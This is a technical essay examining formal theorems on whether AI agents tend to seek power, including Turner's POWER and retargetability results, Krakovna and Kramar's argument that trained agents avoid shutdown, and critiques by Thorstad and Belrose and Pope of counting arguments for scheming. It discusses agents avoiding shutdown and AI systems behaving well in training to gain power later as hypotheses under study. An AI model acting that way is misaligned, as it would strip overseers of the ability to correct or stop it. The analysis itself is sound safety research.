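For a farsighted agent, ranking the options by POWER gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of being optimal, but the ratios differ. The right entrance has a third more POWER than shutdown and is twice as likely to be optimal. At γ = 0.5, the two rankings differ. The left entrance has more POWER than shutdown, and the best course through it averages 0.56 per step, against 0.50 for shutdown. Yet shutdown is optimal for more goals, because its value is a single random draw, which is quite often very high.

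Another post by Turner, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes a similar reversal. An agent can move to a dead end, where it has no further choices, or to a state with a choice still to come. A reward falls below x with probability x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. For a certain discount rate, the post puts the probability of choosing the dead end at about 91%, a much larger figure. That can't be right if the agent stays in the dead end and the rewards are independent. The other route is worth at least some average A of other states' rewards, and A has mean 2/3. The dead end's reward exceeds A with probability 1 − E[A²], which is at most 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so the reversal is possible under this distribution but can only be slight.

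### Why the starting state matters

POWER would be the right guide for someone who had to choose a starting state before learning their goal. An agent that already has a goal and is already in some state chooses differently. In the college example, the POWER of trade school is the same wherever the agent starts, but the probability that the agent is ever at trade school is 1/3 when starting before either school, 0 when starting at college, and 1 when starting at trade school.

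Turner's post on convergent instrumentality gives an everyday example. A person who has to reach a random place on Earth quickly will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but a person who already has a private jet that can fly anywhere won't. Whether "agents tend to go to airports" or "agents tend to acquire computers" is true therefore depends on the agent's starting situation.

In a simple case, the observer can count options. Suppose that every useful course of action ends in a state where the agent can stay, that rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and that γ approaches 1. If the agent can reach k of the n possible end states only by making a particular move, that move is optimal with probability k/n. Turner applies this to a position in noughts and crosses with six possible moves, assuming that the opponent's replies are fixed and each final board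 has a random reward. Five of the moves end the game at once and the sixth leads to five other final boards, so the sixth is optimal for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%.

The rule fails for the two schools because their end states overlap. Trade school gives access to all three careers and college to two of them, but the agent can't have a 3/3 probability of going to trade school first and a 2/3 probability of going to college first. The observer has to work out which route the agent would take to the careers that both schools offer.

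Even where a move towards more options is likely, the agent probably won't keep collecting options forever. In the game above, an agent that prolongs play does so to reach a particular final board, after which it has no choices left. Turner compares this to consumers, who earn money to spend it. In the hall with six rooms, an agent that always kept as many options as possible would stay in the hall, which is optimal for only one goal in seven.

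An agent that tends to pursue power may gain only a little. Thorstad argues that an existential catastrophe would require agents to pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He observes that most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. Among optimal agents with random goals, larger amounts of power can also be less likely to be sought. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to have any of ten goals, the first of which needs one unit of some resource, the second two, and so on up to ten. Gathering each unit takes time the agent would rather save, so it gathers only what its goal needs. It then gathers at least two units with probability 90% and all ten with probability 10%. We can therefore infer little about whether an agent will gather all ten units from the high probability that it will gather at least two.

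### Rewards along the way

The 2/3 figure for college assumes that only the careers carry reward. If the schools carry rewards too, the figure changes, even in the farsighted limit.

Let the two schools and the three careers all have independent uniform rewards. If the third career is the best, which has probability 1/3, the agent goes to trade school. Otherwise it can go straight to college, or it can go to trade school first and reach the same career one step later. The detour adds one step of trade school and takes away one step of the career. As γ approaches 1, the detour is therefore worthwhile whenever trade school has a higher reward than the best career. This means that one uniform draw has to exceed three others, which has probability 1/4. The probability of going to trade school first is

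1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

and the probability of going straight to college is also 1/2. The extra step never becomes negligible, because the two routes lead to the same career and the agent has nothing else to compare.

Turner and colleagues give the figures 1/3 and 2/3 for an environment in which the two options have the same POWERs as the two schools and every state has an independent uniform reward. If the more powerful state leads to the less powerful one in a single extra step, as trade school leads to college, these figures seem mistaken and should be 1/2 each. A longer detour supports their conclusion better. With two extra steps, the agent takes the more powerful route first with probability 46%, and this approaches 42% as the detour gets longer. It never falls to 1/3 because, for one goal in eight, all three careers are worth less than 1/2, the average reward along a very long detour,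 so the agent prefers the detour.

An agent that maximises average reward loses no reward by taking the detour. Trade school is then optimal for every goal, and going straight to college is optimal for two thirds of them, so the same map supports three forecasts.

| Assumptions | Trade school first | Straight to college |
|---|---|---|
| Only careers carry reward, any γ between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
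| Every state carries an independent uniform reward, γ approaches 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The agent maximises average reward and splits ties equally | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Some predictions don't depend on these assumptions. In every row, the agent ends up in each career with probability 1/3 and attends college at some point with probability 2/3. An observer can often ignore the rewards along the way when predicting only where the agent ends up, but needs them to predict whether it will pass through trade school.

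If rewards are coarse, even the agent's destination can depend on the states it passes through. In the eight-state environment, with each state's reward set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, an agent that maximises average reward and splits ties equally has a 26% probability of shutdown. An agent with γ just below 1 breaks many of those ties by comparing the rewards at the entrances. Shutdown, when rewarded, gives that reward from the first step, whereas a given entrance gives no reward under half of all goals. The probability of shutdown therefore rises to 36%, and the probability of going right falls from 45% to 38%. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't undo this, because early rewards still decide between options that tie in the long run.

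### Uncertainty about the discount rate

The observer usually doesn't know the discount rate γ either, so they should compute the forecast for each plausible rate and average the results, weighted by how probable each rate is. In the eight-state environment with uniform rewards, an observer who thinks γ is equally likely to be near 0, equal to 0.5 or near 1 should assign 39% to right, 31% to left and 30% to shutdown. Using only the average rate of 0.5 gives 37% for right, 31% for left and 32% for shutdown, which wrongly ranks shutdown above left.

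For any one reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises, so beyond some threshold, making the agent more farsighted doesn't change its choices. But no single threshold works for every reward function. For example, if the right upper state has reward 1, shutdown has 1 − ε and every other state has 0, the agent shuts down until γ exceeds 1 − ε, which can be arbitrarily close to 1.

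These exceptions may be rare. At γ = 0.99, the probability of shutdown under uniform rewards is 23.8%, close to the limit of 23.5%, because each room is only two steps away. If the agent had to walk through a corridor of 100 states to get to either room, with an independent uniform reward at each state, what it could do in the room would count for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full value. The probability of shutdown would then be about 40%. The limit as γ approaches 1 is the same with or without the corridor, so the observer can't learn of this difference from a theorem about the limit.

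Whether 0.99 counts as farsighted also depends on how long a step is. At 0.99, a reward 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one. Those 69 steps last about a minute if each takes a second, and about ten weeks if each takes a day. An observer who models the same environment with steps half as long has to replace 0.99 with its square root, roughly 0.995, to describe the same agent.

An observer can't always infer an agent's discount rate from its behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and discount rate, one can construct a second reward function that makes the same policies optimal at a different rate. For example, the earlier agent with γ = 0.9 shuts down because it gives reward 1 to the right upper state, 0.95 to shutdown, 0.9 to the left lower state and 0 to the rest. An agent with γ = 0.99 has exactly the same optimal policies if these three rewards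 are 0.1, 0.095 and 0.09 and each of the other five states carries a penalty of between 0.81 and 0.9. The same behaviour can therefore come from impatience or from a dislike of travelling. The observer has to choose beliefs about rewards and the discount rate together, because independent uniform rewards imply quite different expectations about behaviour at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.99.

### Caring about the future and being able to see it

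Low farsightedness is different from limited search. In the discussion of Turner's follow-up post, a reader suggested that an agent seeks power as far ahead as its farsightedness reaches. Turner answered that the discount rate measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and that the theorems assume the agent can find the best policy for that rate, however far ahead it must look. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a certain number of steps ahead. Kosoy also suggested that gaining power may be a more robust strategy than heading directly for a goal when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate or circumstances change.

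In the college example, limiting the agent's search changes the forecast, but making it less farsighted doesn't. Suppose again that only careers carry reward. An optimal agent then goes to trade school with probability 1/3 at every discount rate between 0 and 1. Now suppose the agent cares about the distant future but can't tell which career suits it until it has finished its first school. Trade school keeps all three careers available and adds only a short delay, so it is the better choice whatever the agent's goal turns out to be, and the agent goes there with probability 1.

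Limited search can also lead agents away from options. Turner and colleagues imagine an environment with an astronomical number of actions, where half of the first moves lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the next actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, nearly all lead to the same end state, but one action leads to a second end state and another to a third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find both end states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two.

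With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/5, since three of the five end states are there. The agent that knows of only three end states goes right with probability 1/3. An optimal agent can't match that at any γ, because the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, so it goes right with probability at least 1/2.

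## Allowing for imperfect decision-makers

Real agents make mistakes, stop searching when something is good enough, and act on whatever they have learned. Sometimes these limitations don't change the forecast. If an agent with a random goal chooses among three outcomes, one of them fatal, it survives with probability 2/3 whether it chooses perfectly, carelessly or perversely. Other kinds of error can lower that probability to 1/2 or almost zero.

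### Choice probabilities instead of optimal policies

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces the optimal policy with a function p(X | θ), the probability that an agent with parameters θ brings about an outcome in the set X. The parameters can be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or the reward function used to train the agent. They can also have nothing to do with goals. In one example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses the fatal outcome only at 1.

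A decision procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if permuting its parameters turns any preference for A into a preference for B. In the simplest version, one permutation φ has to work for every θ:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Here φθ is the permuted parameter, such as a utility function with two of its values swapped. A procedure that always chooses A fails the test because changing its parameters never changes its choice.

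The main theorem uses n permutations. Each must turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B and that the procedure allows. No two permutations may ever produce the same new setting. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A, by the same matching that gave the n-to-1 bound for optimal agents.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player either dies by running into a ghost or escapes and ends the game with a cherry or an apple. A contains only death, and B contains the two fruits. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible utility functions, and death is best in two of them. Swapping the values of death and the cherry in these two gives the two functions that rank the cherry first, and swapping death and the apple gives the two that rank the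 apple first. These four functions are all different, so an optimal agent survives under four of the six functions and dies under two.

### Rules that depend only on value

The swap works for many rules besides optimal choice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options is retargetable in this way, provided B contains enough relabelled copies of A and the relabelling leaves the whole set of options unchanged.

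This is because such a rule does not depend on labels. If it makes death more likely than survival, swapping the values of death and the cherry also swaps their probabilities. Survival is at least as likely as the cherry alone, so it is now at least as likely as death was before the swap. Death now has the cherry's old probability, so it is no more likely than survival was. Survival is therefore now more likely than death.

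The next table applies four such rules to the Pac-Man example. The anti-optimal agent picks the worst outcome. The satisficing agent picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. The noisy agent follows Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which an outcome with utility u has probability proportional to e^(u/T). The temperature T, here 5, sets the amount of noise.

| Value of death | Optimal | Anti-optimal | Satisficing | Noisy |
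|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 24% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Average probability of death | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Suppose the noisy agent values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. It chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If death and the cherry swap values, the probabilities become 24%, 67% and 9%, and the chance of survival rises from 33% to 76%.

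For the satisficing agent, the result depends on the threshold. If only outcomes worth at least 7 are good enough, the agent behaves like an optimal one, and a swap moves its choice from death to a fruit. With the threshold at 3, two utility functions make survival more likely than death and the other four make them equally likely. None makes death more likely, so there is nothing to retarget. If the threshold is above 10, no outcome is good enough, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent does.

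All four averages are the same because the six utility functions and the rules treat the outcomes alike, so each outcome has an overall probability of 1/3. In terms of the earlier formula, avoiding death is optimal with probability p = 2/3. The noisy agent avoids death with probability a = 0.83 when that is optimal and b = 0.33 when it isn't. Its mistakes in the two directions offset exactly, so its overall probability of avoiding death is 2/3 × 0.83 + 1/3 × 0.33, which is again 2/3.

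### What noise does to the forecast

As the temperature rises, the noisy agent gets closer to choosing uniformly at random among the three outcomes. The agent might instead make errors only in a first choice between running into the ghost and escaping, where it compares death with the better of the two fruits. The last two columns of the table give the chance of survival under each model, averaged over the six utility functions.

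| Temperature | Death, if worth 10 | Death, if worth 5 | Death, if worth 0 | Survival, noise over outcomes | Survival, noise over first moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.01% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 67% | 63% |
| 20 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 67% | 54% |
| 100 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 67% | 51% |
| No limit | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

*The first three columns of percentages are for noise over outcomes.*

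An observer can find out how much of a forecast is due to goals by comparing it with the forecast for an agent that makes the same kind of choice but ignores its goal. With noise over outcomes, both forecasts are 67% at every temperature. The agent tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, so an observer could make the same forecast by counting outcomes, without any theory of goals. With noise over first moves, an agent that ignores its goal survives half the time. Goals therefore add 13 percentage points at a temperature of 5 and about one at 100.

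The theorem counts the utility functions that make survival more likely than death, which hides this difference. With noise over outcomes, the count is four out of six at low temperatures. Above a temperature of about 10.4, it is six out of six, because even an agent that values death most is more likely to survive than to die. The count therefore rises as the goals matter less, although the average probability of survival never changes. With noise over first moves, the count is four out of six at every temperature, while the average probability falls from 67% towards 50%. An observer should therefore average the choice probabilities and not rely on the count.

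An agent can also make errors while carrying out its choice. Suppose that escaping requires the correct turn at each of ten two-way junctions. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and can carry out its choice survives with probability 2/3, while one that turns at random at every junction survives with probability 1/1,024. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Their results can hold even if an agent chooses an outcome for poor reasons, but the agent must be able to reach that outcome.

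In the eight-state environment, noise can raise or lower the forecast probability of shutdown. An optimal farsighted agent with independent uniform rewards shuts down with probability 23.5%. The probability is 33% for an agent that picks its first move at random and 9% for one that picks one of the eleven courses at random. Knowing only that an agent is "noisy" is therefore not enough to correct a forecast.

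### Choosing after learning

An agent often has to find out what its options are worth. Turner and Tadepalli consider this for the first action in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. In their simplified problem, each action has a fixed reward. The agent usually repeats the action that has done best so far, sometimes tries another, and finally settles on the best one it has found.

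Suppose the agent experiments on one trial in ten, choosing evenly among the four actions it doesn't currently favour. After 100 trials, the chance that it has never tried the best action is at most 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, and after 1,000 trials it is at most about one in 100 billion. With enough trials, swapping the rewards of two actions nearly always swaps what the agent learns to do. The agent therefore settles on one of the other four actions under at least four times as many reward functions as it settles on going down.

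This result is about actions, and it can conflict with a result about outcomes. Suppose that the player dies unless the first action is to go down. If the rewards are for first actions, the agent learns a fatal one for about four fifths of the permutations. But most reward functions favour going down if the rewards are for where the player ends up, because surviving lets the player reach many more places. The observer therefore has to know whether the parameters control rewards for actions or for outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

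### What the Montezuma's Revenge analysis shows

Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. They start with an agent that is rewarded only for the last screen it sees and always reaches the best screen available. Some screens can appear only if the player has left the room, because they show other rooms, or items and scores that the player can't get without leaving. If these screens outnumber all other reachable screens by at least n to 1, then for every reward function, at least n times as many of its permutations make the agent leave as make it stay.

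This result is proven, but for an agent that nobody could build by brute force. Finding the best final screen by exhaustive search would mean checking up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of actions, a number with 699 digits. The result also depends heavily on counting, since an agent that picks a final screen at random and goes there has the same tendency to leave, whatever the rewards are.

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the argument is informal. The reward now depends only on the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet in the player's final inventory. Staying in the first room yields a key at most, while an agent that can explore the next three rooms can also get a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if such an agent stays there, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would make it leave.

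The example needs the swap only for agents that fail to collect both the sword and the key. In the paper's own description, the agent can finish with both. If both have positive value, this is better than having only the key, so an optimal agent leaves for every such reward function.

Whether a training algorithm is retargetable also depends on how well it explores. The deep Q-network, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games, never even gets the first key in this one, so rewards for items never affect its training and it stays in the first room whatever the four numbers are. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, probably explores well enough that changing the numbers would change where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from how the algorithms perform with the game's usual score, not from experiments with permuted rewards.

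They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can train an agent for many different tasks. As a test, they imagine rewarding an agent only for being at the starting point, then moving that reward to the end of the game. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put in the first case, but in 2022 most could not learn to finish the game in the second. They thought that agents of the time posed no danger of resisting shutdown because they couldn't learn such complex behaviour, and that this protection would disappear as training improved. An observer therefore has to check each new system's abilities.

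Going from games to the real world requires the further assumption that different rewards in training give the agent different goals. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation, and in his thesis Turner makes the prediction only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

### Options the agent can find

In the deep Q-network example, options exist but the agent never finds them. Turner and colleagues discuss the same problem in an appendix, using the environment described earlier, which has two end states on the left and three on the right, two of which are almost impossible to find.

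The usual definition of POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. By that definition, as Turner and colleagues point out, a person would have the power to win the lottery, since some way of choosing a ticket wins. They therefore define POWER for a bounded agent using a function, pol, which gives the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. The agent's POWER in a state is the normalised average value it obtains from the next step onwards by following those policies.

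Turner and colleagues compare three stages of knowledge. In the first, the agent acts at random. In the second, it can reach every end state except the two hidden ones, and in the third it can reach all five. The table gives results for independent uniform rewards and an agent that maximises average reward.

| What the agent can do | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | Probability of going right |
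|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reach three end states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The agent's POWER at the start rises as it learns, but the probability that it goes right first falls and then rises. An observer who extrapolated from the first two stages would wrongly predict a further fall in the third.

The theorem about retargetable choice can be applied to the middle stage if the observer counts only the options the agent knows how to reach. The agent knows how to reach two options on the left and one on the right, so at least twice as many permutations favour left as favour right. Counting every option in the environment would give the opposite majority. The observer therefore needs to know what the agent has learned to do as well as what is possible.

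### What the observer still has to show

The theorem no longer requires optimality, but it still gives every parameter setting equal weight. In the example with settings 1 to 6, five of the six settings avoid the fatal outcome. But if nine in ten agents are made with setting 1, the fatal one, at least 90% of agents die. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorems to apply to later extensions, and his objection to counting permutations does apply to this one.

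The permuted settings must also be possible. Suppose the designers of the Pac-Man agent would use only the two utility functions that rank death first. Each swap then produces a function they would never use, so the theorem no longer applies, and an optimal agent always dies. Permuting some settings doesn't change them. For example, if every item in *Montezuma's Revenge* is worth zero, an agent whose default is to stay in the first room will stay there.

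The decision rule can also favour particular outcomes. A quantilizer, a proposed design for a cautious agent, starts from a base distribution over options and picks at random from the best part of it, for example the best half. If the base distribution gives the three Pac-Man outcomes equal probability, the agent dies with probability 67%, 33% or 0%, depending on whether death has utility 10, 5 or 0. The average is one third, as for the other rules. If the base distribution instead gives death a probability of 90% and each fruit 5%, the agent dies with probability 100%, 90% or 80%. Death is more likely than survival for all six utility functions, so no permutation of the utilities can retarget the agent.

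Even when the theorem applies, comparisons between pairs of options can go round in a circle. Suppose a parameter has three equally likely settings, which give three options these probabilities:

| Setting | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| Second | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Third | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Option 1 is more likely than option 2 at two of the three settings, option 2 is more likely than option 3 at two, and option 3 is more likely than option 1 at two. Yet each option has an overall probability of 1/3.

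## Allowing for goals shaped by training

A trained agent's goal has to fit what the agent did in training, which the distributions considered so far mostly leave out. For example, if an agent has switched itself off on request ten thousand times in training, its goal must be consistent with doing so. Fitting the training behavior rules out most reward functions, but the ones that remain can still differ in every situation that training didn't cover.

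### Probable and predictive objectives

Rohin Shah argued in 2023 that forecasts about an AI system's "objective" need a definition of "objective" that is both probable and predictive. A definition is probable if we have good reason to expect future systems to have objectives in that sense. It is predictive if knowing a system's objective would let us work out what the system will do in situations unlike those in its training. Shah could not find a definition that met both conditions.

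"Objective" could mean the reward function that the designers used in training. Every system trained by reward has one, but many systems do something else when circumstances change. It could instead mean a part of the network that scores possible outcomes and determines every choice. Identifying such a part would help predict behaviour, but we have no strong reason to expect every capable network to contain one. Or it could mean any reward function that the agent's behaviour in training maximised. There are always many such functions, and they imply different behaviour in other situations.

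Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to use this last definition to predict what a trained agent will do. They propose that the reward functions that fit the training can differ in almost every other way in a new situation, but under most of them the agent still does better by avoiding shutdown.

### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored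 it and went to the end of the level.

Suppose a trained agent is in a state it has never visited. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead to more unvisited states. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent collects the shutdown reward once and nothing afterwards, but if it enters a room where it can stay, it collects the room's reward at every step. At a discount rate γ, staying in a room one step away provides V = 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, counting the first in full, so V is 10 at γ = 0.9. The theorem also covers states the agent must leave and return to, for which V is smaller.

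The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal in the set. Its reward must then be at least V times the room's reward. If V is above 1, shutdown has the higher reward of the two.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward V times in the room, or the lower one once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal still belongs to the training-compatible set.
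4. If there are n such rooms, there are n such swaps. By the same matching argument as before, each goal that favours shutdown then has n different partners that favour avoiding it.

For example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 once, each room gives 0.05 per step, and γ = 0.9. Shutting down is worth 1 and staying in a room is worth 0.5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one room, staying in that room is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0.05.

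So at least n times as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down, and the share that favour avoiding it is at least n/(n + 1). With nine rooms, the share is at least 9/10. This is the earlier retargetability theorem, applied only to goals that fit the training.

A small exception is a goal that gives zero reward to shutdown and to everything else the agent can reach. The agent is then indifferent, and swapping zeros changes nothing, so if it shuts down by default, it has no partners that avoid shutdown. An agent that cares only about things found in its training environment could have such a goal.

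### A reward that comes only once

The theorem requires a high discount rate, but in most cases it doesn't have to be very high. If the agent needs k steps to reach a room where it can stay, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), which must be above 1.

| Steps to the room | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

At γ = 0.99, the theorem covers every such room within 459 steps.

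The requirement is so mild because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. In the eight-state environment, an agent that is off collects that reward at every step. The earlier agent with γ = 0.9, whose reward was 1 for the right upper state and 0.95 for shutdown, chose to shut down. Swapping those two rewards would only give it a stronger reason to do so. If it could collect the 0.95 only once, it would have gone right even without the swap.

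The assumption that no reward is negative also matters more than it seems. The next table gives the probability that shutdown is optimal at γ = 0.9, with nine rooms one step away and all ten rewards independent and uniform.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| −1 to 0 | 65% | 10% |

When the agent is rewarded for shutdown only once and rewards are positive, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room. When rewards are negative, the agent loses reward at every step it spends in a room, and shutting down ends the losses. At γ = 0.99, the 65% rises to 96%. Negative rewards are plausible, because designers often penalise an agent slightly for every step so that it finishes quickly. If the agent receives a reward at every step while it is off, adding the same amount to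 all rewards doesn't change which policy is optimal, because the discounted visits add up to the same total for every policy.

Krakovna and Kramar's figure of 9/10 is a minimum for any pattern of nonnegative rewards, and the actual probability can be much closer to 1. But before using this figure, an observer has to decide whether an agent would value being off as a single event or as a lasting condition, and whether it could give running a negative reward.

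### Options the agent turned down in training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The proof doesn't need this assumption if n counts only unvisited rooms. But it does need a condition that the paper doesn't list, which is that the agent couldn't have reached the unvisited states during training.

Suppose the agent trained in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a door to the new situation, and it always stayed in the room. With γ = 0.99, this behaviour fits a goal that gives 0.9 to shutdown and nothing to the nine new rooms, because staying has a discounted return of 50 and the door leads to a single reward of 0.9. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one new room, going through the door and settling in that room has a return of about 89, so an agent with the swapped goal would have left. The swapped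 goal therefore doesn't fit the training, and step 3 of the proof fails.

The condition holds if the new situation could not have come up in training, or if the agent had already explored everything it could reach. When the condition fails, the agent's choices in training are evidence of what it values. An agent that knew what was behind the door and stayed in the room has shown that it doesn't value anything behind the door much more than what it already had.

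### What training reveals about unvisited states

When the condition holds, an agent that plans optimally behaves the same way in training whatever rewards its goal assigns to the unvisited states. An observer can then learn about those rewards from the agent's behaviour only if they are related to the rewards of visited states. For example, the agent might value a new off switch the same way as the old one.

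Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This can't be true without a limit on the size of rewards, because multiplying a compatible goal by any positive number gives another compatible goal. The theorem needs only the weaker assumption that swapping the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal equally probable. But under that assumption, training provides no information about how the agent values one unvisited state relative to another. With nine rooms, the probability of avoiding shutdown is then at least 9/10 both for an agent that shut down on request in all ten thousand training episodes and for one that refused every time.

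The observer can relax the assumption and suppose only that no goal is more than k times as probable as any of its swapped partners. The probability of shutdown is then at most k/(k + n), as in the earlier bound for unknown distributions. With nine rooms, the bound is 10% for k = 1, 53% for k = 10 and 92% for k = 100. So if training makes the agent 100 times as likely to carry over its preference for shutting down as to move that preference to any particular new room, the theorem is compatible with an agent that nearly always shuts down.

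The CoinRun result shows that training provides information about how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations, although Krakovna and Kramar use it to illustrate how a goal can go wrong. Suppose the altered level has 1,000 places where the agent could end up. If the rewards of unvisited states were interchangeable, the agent would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the end of the level, and the same chance of choosing the coin. The real agent went to the end of the level because it had always gone there in training. It learned the wrong rule, but an observer who knew the training levels could have identified that rule as one of two likely candidates.

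### Thorstad on permuted goals

Thorstad calls facts about permuted goals motivationally inert, because an agent maximises the values it has, not rearrangements of them. His earlier example of robbing an old lady was meant to show that the agent also could not easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint about what he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. An observer wants to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, but a count over all permutations describes what might happen if designers used no judgement. Thorstad allows that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but that claim needs an argument.

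Krakovna and Kramar's theorem avoids part of this objection because it holds the agent's values fixed in familiar situations. If Thorstad's upbringing taught him not to rob old ladies, every goal in his training-compatible set rules that out. But suppose his upbringing did not cover old men. The set then includes a Thorstad who would rob an old man, and under the uniform draw, that version is at least as likely as one who would help him. Almost anyone who knew Thorstad would think the robber less likely, because people who learn not to rob one sort of person usually don't rob others.

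Thorstad expects something similar of capable AI systems. He thinks an agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

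This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it came up with the plan itself, because a model with different goals could give the same answer. Thorstad's earlier paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation for this reason, and his evidence there is about understanding. His claim that the known examples of goals going wrong in new situations mostly come from very simple systems is better supported.

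### Counting functions and counting networks

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a different argument with the same structure. Joe Carlsmith had considered this argument in a report on "scheming", which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Schemers can have a wide variety of goals, whereas a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. According to this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

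Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that has learned a real pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers. By the same reasoning, there are more networks that only memorise, so training should nearly always produce one.

They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. If we pick a function at random from all those that get the 992 examples right, the probability that it gets more than half of the other questions right starts with a decimal point and about 185 million zeros. Yet networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen before.

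Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, which produced networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but still ended at one with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

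The criticism fits Krakovna and Kramar's theorem even better than it fits Carlsmith's argument. Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume a uniform draw, which is the assumption that failed in the addition example. Carlsmith preferred a looser argument that, because there seem to be "lots of ways" to become a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason against it.

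Still, the failure is not a reason to ignore the possibility of bad goals. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to worry that they would memorise their training data, and experiments removed the worry. But those experiments mostly tested accuracy on questions of the same general kind as those in training. An agent's first real chance to prevent its own shutdown may differ much more from anything in its training.

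Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that the parody should count settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of functions, because many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has 100 bits of memory. A general rule takes up 20 bits, and the other 80 can have any values without affecting what the network does, so 2^80 settings implement the rule. Memorising the training answers takes 60 bits, and the remaining 40 determine what the network does with new questions, which gives 2^40 different functions with one setting each. Although there are about a trillion memorising functions and only one general rule, about a trillion times as many settings implement the rule as implement all the memorising functions combined.

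This explains why networks generalise, but not which goals they acquire. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A design is very simple if it specifies only that the network has some goal and lets whatever bits happen to be in memory determine that goal. Specifying helpfulness as the goal takes more bits.

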